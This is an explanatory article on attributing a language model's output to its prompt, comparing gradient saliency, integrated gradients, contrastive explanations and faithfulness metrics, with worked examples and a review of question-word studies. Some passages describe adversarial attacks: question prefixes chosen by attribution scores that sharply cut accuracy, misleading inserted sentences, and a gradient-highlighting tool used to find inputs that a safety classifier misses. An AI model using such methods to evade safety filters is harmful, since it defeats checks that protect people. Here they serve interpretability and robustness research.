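# Explaining a language model's output from its prompt: saliency, embedding projection and question-token analysis compared

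## What it means to explain an output from its prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. When the continuation is wrong or surprising, readers may want to know which part of the prompt produced it. Most methods for finding out give each prompt token an attribution score, which measures how much the token contributed to a given output. A saliency map shows the prompt with every token shaded by its score.

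Such scores take fairly little compute but are hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of why a model with billions of parameters produced one word and not another. This is a problem when methods disagree. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied three related scoring methods to one model's prediction of the word "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and got three different maps.

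A simpler case is the prompt "Joel complains about those", which a competent model of English continues with "drivers" and not "driver". *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes this test item from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar.

### From the prompt to the next word

Such models are usually decoder-only transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens. This example treats each word as one token, making four in all, although a real tokeniser might split "Joel" or "complains". Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is its row in a large table of numbers. From this point on, the model works with four vectors, one for each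 position in the prompt.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position take in information from other positions. For each position, this step computes weights for the positions it can draw on, forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from them, and adds the result to the vector already there. A feed-forward step then processes each position's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called the hidden state, written $h_i^{\ell}$.

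Attention in these models runs backwards only: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The hidden state over "about" therefore carries information about "Joel complains about" and nothing about "those". Only the hidden state over "those" has had access to the whole prompt, and the next word comes from it. The language model head, a final matrix $W_U$, turns that last hidden state (after a rescaling step) into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

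$$z = h_n^{L}\,W_U, \qquad P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $n$ is the last position, $L$ the last layer, and $z_w$ the logit of token $w$. Suppose "drivers" has a logit of 7 and "driver" a logit of 4. The ratio of their probabilities is then $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1. Both probabilities can still be small, because thousands of other tokens also receive some probability, but if the next token is one of these two, it is "drivers" with a probability of about 0.95.

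Many explanation methods use the gradient of some quantity the model computes, such as the logit of "drivers" minus the logit of "driver". Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which that quantity would change if one number in one token's embedding increased very slightly while everything else stayed fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the entries for every number in every embedding, and researchers then combine each token's entries into one score. However, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient for the embedding of "those" is near zero, even if deleting the word would change the output a great deal.

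### Three questions about one prompt

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each token. The gradient is one way to estimate this, and masking is a more direct one: remove "those", for example, and the preference for "drivers" may fall. Some researchers have used attention weights as scores, since the model computes them anyway, but Ferrando and colleagues report that the field generally regards raw attention weights as a poor guide to what drives a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER* that this is likely because a network mixes its inputs as it processes them. For example, a large weight on the position of "about" in a late layer applies to a vector that already contains a good deal of information from "complains".

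An explanation also depends on which feature of the output it is meant to explain. Explaining "drivers" on its own means accounting at once for the next word being a noun, being plural, and naming something people complain about. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) proposes separating these by explaining why the model produced one token rather than a specified alternative. Its example is "Can you stop the dog from", continued by "barking". An ordinary gradient method usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" shifts the evidence to "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" shifts it to "stop". For Joel's complaint, contrasting "drivers" with "driver" isolates the choice of number, the only part of the prediction that the grammar determines.

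Embedding projection shows what each token's hidden state already predicts. The language model head normally acts only on the last hidden state of the last token, but it can be applied to others. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known version, the logit lens, which applies the head to the hidden states of earlier layers to show how a prediction develops. Feng and colleagues also apply the head to every token of the prompt. At "about", this gives the words the model predicts after "Joel complains about", and at "those", the words it predicts after the whole prompt. If the plural becomes more likely relative to the singular from "about" to "those", it is reasonable to attribute the change to "those".

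At the last layer, a projection is the next-token prediction the model would make if the text stopped there. At earlier layers, it is more of an interpretation, and Ferrando and colleagues note that for some models the logit lens fails to produce plausible tokens.

Question-token analysis measures how words that an investigator has picked affect the answer. For example, the investigator might replace "those" with "that" and check whether "driver" becomes more likely than "drivers". Yin and Neubig would call this a counterfactual question, since the investigator is looking for a change to the input that makes the alternative more likely. In practice, the chosen word, such as "who" or "not", tends to be in a question or an instruction, and the output is a whole answer. An investigator can also score the chosen words with gradients instead of editing them.

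These approaches can disagree about a word and both be correct. The gradient at "Joel" might be large because small shifts in a name's embedding affect many later computations, even if replacing "Joel" with "Anna" leaves "drivers" well ahead of the alternatives. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to a vector, while the replacement tests a change that a user could make.

These methods all explain an output in terms of its prompt. Circuit tracing instead looks for components inside the network, such as particular attention heads, that work together to carry out the task.

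### What each method needs access to

Gradient saliency, attention saliency and embedding projection require running the model from its weights, because they rely on its gradients, attention weights or hidden states. Masking a token or swapping a word only requires comparing output probabilities before and after the change. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) build an attribution score from output probabilities alone. They note that these probabilities are easy to obtain when a model runs locally, as opposed to through a chatbot or a vendor's API.

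Commercial interfaces return few log probabilities or none. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. Some newer Gemini models may return none either. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. Even when the top 20 are available, users can't compute the contrast between "driver" and "drivers" if "driver" isn't among them.

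When only the output text is available, one can run the prompt many times with "those" and many times with "that", and count the plurals. For longer outputs, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test that prompts the model again with only some of the original sentences and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still supports the original claim. Comparing output text works on any system that accepts a prompt, but it needs many more runs and gives a coarser measurement.

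### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a saliency map shades "those" darkest. English speakers will find this convincing because "those" requires a plural noun. But the model may have produced "drivers" for another reason. Perhaps plural nouns usually followed "complains about" in its training text, and that phrase was enough to make it predict a plural. The map would then fit English grammar but misrepresent how the model produced the word.

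*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a saliency map that shades "complains about" and leaves "those" white looks like a mistake, but it could be completely faithful.

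Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that reads well but is false. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not prove them faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one.

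By that standard, much evaluation measures plausibility. Yin and Neubig wrote rules that pick out the word that should decide each grammatical choice. For sentences like Joel's, the rule selects the determiner, "those", and a method does well if it ranks that word near the top. Contrastive explanations did better than ordinary ones on this test, but the test measures only agreement with grammatical rules.

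Ding and Koehn tested plausibility and faithfulness separately. In their plausibility test, when the model correctly predicts a plural verb, some plural noun in the text should score higher than every singular one. When the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, some singular noun should score higher than every plural one. On newspaper sentences with a transformer, the plain gradient passed 55 percent of the time. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, passed 73 percent, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, passed 84 percent. Their faithfulness test checks whether the scores stay the same under changes that should not affect the model's reasoning, such as turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because".

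No explanation will pass every such test, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Putting a number on faithfulness

The most common way of doing so is to take the highest-scored tokens at their word. If they really produced the output, removing them should damage it, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two formulas for ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its original output $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation picks out. Then

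$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with those tokens removed. Comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because it measures what the model loses when it has nothing but the chosen tokens to go on.

Both formulas need a decision about how many tokens count as chosen. To avoid resting everything on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average over several, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

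$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ holds the top tokens up to the $k$-th cut-off, and $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cut-offs. The five cut-offs are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. At $k=0$ no tokens have been removed, so that term is zero. For sufficiency, $m(r_k)_j$ replaces $m(x \setminus r_k)_j$.

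Joel's prompt has only four words, too few for percentage cut-offs, so we use cut-offs after one, two and three words. We compare two explanations, one that ranks the words "those", "about", "complains", "Joel" and another that ranks them "complains", "Joel", "about", "those". The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is the probability of "drivers" when the only options are "drivers" and "driver".

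| Top words chosen | "Those" first: chosen words removed | "Those" first: only chosen words kept | "Complains" first: chosen words removed | "Complains" first: only chosen words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

For the ranking that starts with "those", the drops from 0.95 are 0, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, so the AOPC for comprehensiveness is 1.20 / 4 = 0.30. For the ranking that starts with "complains", it is (0 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.07) / 4, or about 0.03. The AOPC for sufficiency is about 0.14 for the first ranking and 0.41 for the second. By both measures, the ranking that starts with "those" is more faithful to this imaginary model. If the model relied on "complains about" instead, the other ranking would score better, regardless of which words matter grammatically.

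The two measures can also give different results. In "Joel complains about those two", either "those" or "two" is enough to indicate a plural. An explanation that names only "those" would score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "two" still indicates a plural after "those" is removed.

ERASER's models were classifiers, but the formulas also apply to text generation, with the next token in place of the class. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for instance, replaces the embeddings of the top tokens with zeros and records the change in the probability of the correct next token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the usual tests for this kind of explanation, but treats them as specific diagnostics with limits. One limit Sun gives is that a prompt with words missing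 may be out-of-distribution, unlike anything in the model's training data.

Papers use the same metric names for different measurements. Feng and colleagues compute "AOPC" by starting from a blanked-out prompt and restoring the top tokens, which is closer to ERASER's sufficiency. They compute "sufficiency" by removing the top tokens from the full prompt, which is closer to ERASER's comprehensiveness. Both metrics measure the probability that remains, whereas ERASER's measure the drop in probability. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) computes AOPC by removing top tokens, as ERASER does, but reverses the sign, so a more negative number is better. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which tokens were added or removed and whether higher or lower scores are better.

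ERASER's results include a case where the more plausible method scored lower on faithfulness. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the passages people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a ranking measure where random scores get 0.259. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure, at 0.187 against 0.129, with random scores at 0.058. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, however, LIME did better on both.

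## Which question words a model relies on: integrated gradients in question answering

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) computed an attribution score for every question word in three systems, which answered questions about photographs, tables and passages of text. At the time, these tasks were usually handled by different networks. Many words that ought to matter, such as nouns, got scores near zero, while words like "how" and "many" often got high ones. Mudrakarta and colleagues then used the scores to predict which changes to a question would break a system, and tested these predictions by running the systems on the changed questions. The networks are outdated and don't resemble today's large language models, but the same check applies to any model.

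### Two simple scores

There are several ways to combine a token's gradient entries into one score. Write $f(x)$ for the output under study, such as the probability of a particular answer, $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, set out the two simplest options for text, the gradient norm and input times gradient:

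$$s_i^{\text{norm}} = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{input} \times \text{gradient}} = g_i \cdot x_i$$

The norm is the length of the gradient vector. It is never negative, and it measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved in the direction that affects the output most. Input times gradient also uses the token's embedding. It estimates how much the output would fall if that embedding shrank to zero, and the estimate would be exact if the gradient stayed constant as it shrank. A negative score means that, by this estimate, the token lowers the output.

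The gradient norm and input times gradient can give completely different scores for the same token. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, a token's embedding is (4, −3), and its gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's norm is 5, but input times gradient is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. The output is sensitive to changes in this token's embedding, but not to small changes along the embedding's own direction. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient norm "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for input times gradient.

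Saliency methods can disagree about the same word in a real model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film review that BERT, a language model from 2018, had classified as positive or negative. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while input times gradient gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to associate certain actors with good reviews would not know what to conclude from these scores.

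### Integrated gradients

The gradient norm and input times gradient both use the gradient at the input, so both fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable function equivalent to $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0. Yet $F$ depends only on $x$, and the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0.

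Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is a single number in the input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

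In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, $2 - 0$, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in $F$.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Five points on this path, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.8, while 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5 percent, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. To check whether they have used enough points, users can add up the scores, which should equal $F(x) - F(x')$.

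That last property is called completeness, and it is one of several requirements, or axioms, from which Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method. They had tried to compare attribution methods by experiment and found that they could not tell a bad method from a badly behaved model, or from an artefact of altering the data. So they asked which properties any reasonable method should have:

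- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a score other than zero. The plain gradient violates this in the example above.
- A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they compute it.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores. This is linearity.
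- Two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

Only methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input always meet the second, third and fourth requirements and completeness. Of these methods, only the one that uses the straight path treats interchangeable features equally.

This is a strong argument for integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also leave some room for preference, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is the smaller one all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values,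 which average over the orders in which features could be switched on, give each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients also requires choosing a baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings for text. No real sentence has all-zero embeddings, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the limit of unimportance.

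Their paper already includes a small study of question words. They trained a network to classify questions about a table by whether the answer should be a number, a date, a name, or yes or no. High scores mostly fell on words that indicate the type of answer, such as "how many" for numbers. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" counted as evidence that the answer was yes or no.

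### "How symmetrical are the white bricks?"

Taly and Sundararajan, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, also co-wrote the 2018 study. The first system it tests answers questions about photographs. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reads the question one word at a time and picks out relevant parts of the image. The system then chooses among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It answered 61.1 percent of the validation questions correctly, compared with 66.7 percent for the best system at the time.

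Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same photograph with an empty question as the baseline. The scores therefore divide up how much the question changes the probability of the answer, compared with the image alone. They left out cases where the system gave the same answer to the empty question, because the question then made no difference worth dividing.

For a photograph of a building, the system correctly answers "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Integrated gradients gave high scores to only a few words, including "how" and "bricks" but not "symmetrical". If the scores are right, replacing "symmetrical" should not change the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked how spherical the bricks were, how soon they were fading and how fast they were speaking, and the system answered "very" each time. These answers support the scores, even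 though the scores seemed implausible.

Mudrakarta and colleagues next tested the whole validation set, since a few odd questions about one photograph prove little. They listed the words that most often had the top score in a question, deleted every other word from every question, and measured how often the system was still right. When the only word left was "color", accuracy was more than half of what it had been with full questions. The next five words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the system uses such words to determine what type of answer to give, then picks a likely answer of that type for the image.

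With empty questions, the system still reached 44.3 percent of its original accuracy, answering about 27 percent of questions correctly using only the image and what it had learned about likely answers. Most of the accuracy that remained with "color" would therefore have remained without it. Both figures support the broader finding that the system made little use of the wording of questions.

The objection that shortened texts are out-of-distribution has less force here than usual, because what needs explaining is how much accuracy remained.

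In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten such nouns, 75.6 percent of the questions that the system had originally answered correctly still got the same answer. This is consistent with the scores, but how strongly it supports them is unclear, because the test was not repeated with high-scoring nouns. If those had left as many answers unchanged, the result would show only that the system's answers often don't depend on the subject of the question.

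### Prefixes and control prefixes

Mudrakarta and colleagues included such a comparison in their strongest experiment. They wrote three phrases that contain high-scoring words but add nothing to a question, and put each in front of every question. They also wrote three equally empty phrases using low-scoring words.

| Phrase before the question | Scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
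| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

They also counted an attack as successful if any of the three phrases in a group made the system answer wrongly. By this measure, accuracy fell to 19 percent for the high-scoring phrases and to 46.9 percent for the controls.

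Without the controls, the fall to 19 percent would show only that the system is fragile. Any added phrase makes a question longer and less like the training data, and three attempts give three chances of an error. The control phrases have the same disadvantages, but they lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with 42 for the other phrases. The two groups differ mainly in how the system had scored their words on other questions, so the scores helped predict how the system would behave on new questions.

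The comparison is limited because there are only three phrases on each side, people wrote them by hand, and the high-scoring ones are longer on average. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and are 17 points apart. The scores also may not have been needed to find "what is the answer to", since anyone might have guessed that it would confuse a system that relies on opening words like "what". "In not many words" would have been harder to guess without the scores.

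### Tables and passages

The second system, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns a question into a short program of four operations and the columns they apply to, then runs it on the table. It answered 33.5 percent of validation questions correctly. Because the model chooses each operation separately, Mudrakarta and colleagues could score the question words for each operation and see which word had triggered it.

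For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the program included the operation "first", which picks the first row of the table, although the question requires finding a maximum. "Gold" had the highest score for this choice, while "most" counted against it. The answer was correct only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. The system's accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent on tables altered to test for this kind of dependence on row order.

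Other choices hardly depended on the question. Given a table and an empty question, the system still produced a program, and about 37 percent of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default. For tables of Olympic medals, the default included an operation that leaves out the last row, which is sensible when that row holds the totals but causes errors otherwise.

The model relied on small words that should not have affected its answers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation, and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting all such words across the validation set lowered accuracy from 33.5 to 28.5 percent. This is a practical problem because people often leave these words out when they type a search.

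Mudrakarta and colleagues repeated the prefix experiment here, adding phrases before or after the question. Four phrases built from trigger words together lowered accuracy to 3.3 percent, while two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", together lowered it to 27.1 percent. These figures exaggerate the contrast because four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two, but just two of the trigger phrases together still lowered accuracy to 5.6 percent. Individually, each trigger phrase also lowered accuracy more than either control phrase did, in both positions.

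The third system finds answers in passages of text. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that such systems often go wrong when someone adds a misleading sentence to the passage. This system still answered "Who was Count of Melfi" correctly when the added sentence was "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", but not when it was "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi". Mudrakarta and colleagues proposed that an added sentence is more likely to cause a wrong answer if it keeps the high-scoring question words.

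They checked this on 1,000 added sentences, of which 508 had fooled the system. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question fooled it 37 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the rest. These percentages imply groups of roughly 400 and 600 sentences, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is still weaker evidence than the prefixes, because a sentence that lacks an important noun also has less in common with the question overall and may be less misleading for that reason alone. Comparing these sentences with ones that lack a low-scoring noun would have separated the two explanations.

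### Why the scores can also fail

The prefix experiments show that integrated gradients can help predict how a model will behave, but they are not guaranteed to. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves as its input changes.

The result holds when the method is complete and linear and the model comes from a moderately rich class. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. A class is moderately rich, roughly, if its models' outputs can change in one region of the input space without changing everywhere else, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

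An integrated gradients score doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output, as two functions of one variable illustrate. The function $G(x) = x/2$ rises steadily, while $H$ rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls as $H(x) = 3 - x$. Both are 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, so by completeness the score is 1 in both cases. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises $G$ and lowers $H$.

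With more features, completeness fixes only the total, and this is where linearity comes in. Suppose the model is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

$$F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Integrated gradients scores each curve separately, giving feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, which depends only on the curve's values at the input and the baseline. Redrawing the curves between and beyond these two points can therefore make the output rise or fall near the input without changing any score. If the model class is rich enough, it also contains the redrawn model.

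Because the two models have identical scores, any rule for reading the scores, even a randomized one, gives the prediction "the output will rise" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is then right with probability $p$ for the model whose output rises and $1 - p$ for the model whose output falls. Its average accuracy across the two models is one half.

The plain gradient does distinguish $G$ from $H$, since at the input it is 1/2 for $G$ and −1 for $H$. Integrated gradients solved the problem of flat regions by averaging the gradient over the whole path, but the average doesn't show the slope at the input. The gradient is better for learning what a tiny change would do, and integrated gradients are better for dividing up the difference from a baseline. Neither task is the same as finding out what happens when a word in the question is changed.

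Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a method can fail does not show how often it fails for trained networks, where the worst case may be rare. In the experiments too, the complete and linear methods often performed about as well as guessing.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model may behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can do anything a short distance away. It becomes informative if gradients and curvatures are known to be small. For example, if the slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the output must keep rising for at least another quarter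 of a unit. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data, and nobody has comparable bounds for a large language model answering a question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The product of two features, each either 0 or 1, gives an idea of the problem. When both are 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Each feature would therefore need a score of 1, but the two scores would then add up to 2 instead of 1. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features together, which for text might mean giving one score to a phrase like "how many".

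Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to define exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, one might want to know whether small edits to a question ever change the answer. If one edit in ten does, the probability that thirty random edits all leave the answer unchanged is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent. This method requires no assumptions about the model's internals, and a few dozen runs take about as much compute as calculating integrated gradients once.

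Mudrakarta and colleagues similarly used the scores to suggest which words to try. To test whether the system ignores "symmetrical", they changed the word and looked at the answer rather than relying on a saliency map. They also measured the effect of the prefixes on the whole validation set. The theorems rule out relying on the map without such tests, but they are no objection to using it to choose what to test, since a bad suggestion only wastes some runs.

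Bastings and colleagues tested how good the suggestions are and found that it depends heavily on details. They added invented tokens to film reviews and online comments and made the label depend on them, for example on which of two tokens came first. Models trained partly on this data were almost always right on a test set of such examples, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. The invented tokens were therefore the ones that mattered, and a good method should rank them at the top.

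Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple cases, while one that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Integrated gradients alone had eight versions, which differed in the baseline, the number of steps and whether they started from logits or probabilities. The success of one version on three networks in 2018 is therefore not a reason to expect another version to succeed on another model.

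### Has saliency taught anyone something new?

Even accurate saliency scores may not be very useful. A saliency map describes one input and offers little help in predicting what a model will do on very different inputs. A researcher could often discover what the map reveals about that input by reading test examples and noticing which features go with which behaviour. On this view, the large literature on saliency has produced very few discoveries.

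The 2018 study gives this criticism some support. Mudrakarta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already tested systems that answer questions about photographs by feeding them longer and longer fragments of each question. Without using gradients, those researchers found that the answer often stopped changing after the first few words. The table results are a better case for saliency. The system answered the question about gold medals correctly, so the test results would not have exposed a problem, but the scores showed that it had linked "gold" with the wrong operation. Bastings and colleagues also mention medical imaging, where heatmaps helped reveal that networks were using doctors' marks on the pictures to predict disease.

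The clearest example with a language model comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), in which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to make a safety filter more reliable. They trained a classifier to recognise when the next sentence of a story injures a character, then paid people to write injuries it would miss, so that they could train it on those too. To help the writers, they built a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norm. Clicking on a token showed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's score.

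Writers took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. For the classifier that had already trained on earlier failures, the averages were 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The tool saved a lot of time on a task that people wanted done, and each new failure was previously unknown. But these times apply to the highlighting and the list of replacements together, and the list could account for most of the gain. It ranks possible changes by their effect on the output, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the highlighting on its own, and they leave comparing the different aids to future work.

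## Question words and template words in few-shot prompts

Many prompts are few-shot, meaning they give the model worked examples of a task before a new case. These examples can add hundreds of tokens that might affect the answer. Some tokens are the content of the examples, and others are template words such as "Question:" and "Answer:", which mark where each part begins. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, computed gradients for the words of the question that follows the examples. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, hid different kinds of token in the examples and measured how accuracy changed.

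### Contrastive gradients

Wu and colleagues took their scores from Yin and Neubig, whose contrastive method compares a target token $y_t$ with an alternative, the foil $y_f$. With $q(y \mid x)$ as the model's output for token $y$ on input $x$, the contrastive gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}\big[\,q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\,\big]$$

The token's score is then either the L1 norm of this vector (the sum of its entries' absolute values) or input times gradient, the dot product $g_i^* \cdot x_i$.

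If $q$ is the logit, the difference in brackets determines the odds between the two words, as it did for "drivers" and "driver". Evidence that favours both words equally cancels out.

One of Yin and Neubig's test sentences begins "Amanda was respected by some". The target is "waitresses" and the foil is "picture". Both nouns can follow "by some", but pictures can't respect anyone, so "respected" should be what favors "waitresses". Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the gradient at "some" is (2, 1) for both words. At "respected" it is (1, 0) for "waitresses" and (−1, 0) for "picture". An ordinary explanation of "waitresses" gives "some" a score of 3 and "respected" a score of 1. The contrastive gradients are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so "some" gets 0 and "respected" gets 2.

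The result depends on the foil. "Waitresses" is plural and "picture" is singular, so a real model might also use "some", which more often comes before a plural, to choose between them. The plural "pictures" would be a better foil for finding out what makes the model predict a word for a person.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2, a 2019 model, had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with input times gradient and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, however, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time even with the contrastive version, barely better than guessing.

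### Chain-of-thought and the words of the question

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wu and colleagues studied whether this changes how much the question's words affect the answer. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They gave it 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering the sentiment of film reviews, coin flips, school mathematics and common sense.

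Every prompt had eight worked examples. In the standard version, each example gave only the answer, such as "The answer is yes." In the chain-of-thought version, each example first gave a short explanation, for instance that two people had flipped the coin and two is even, so the coin was still heads up.

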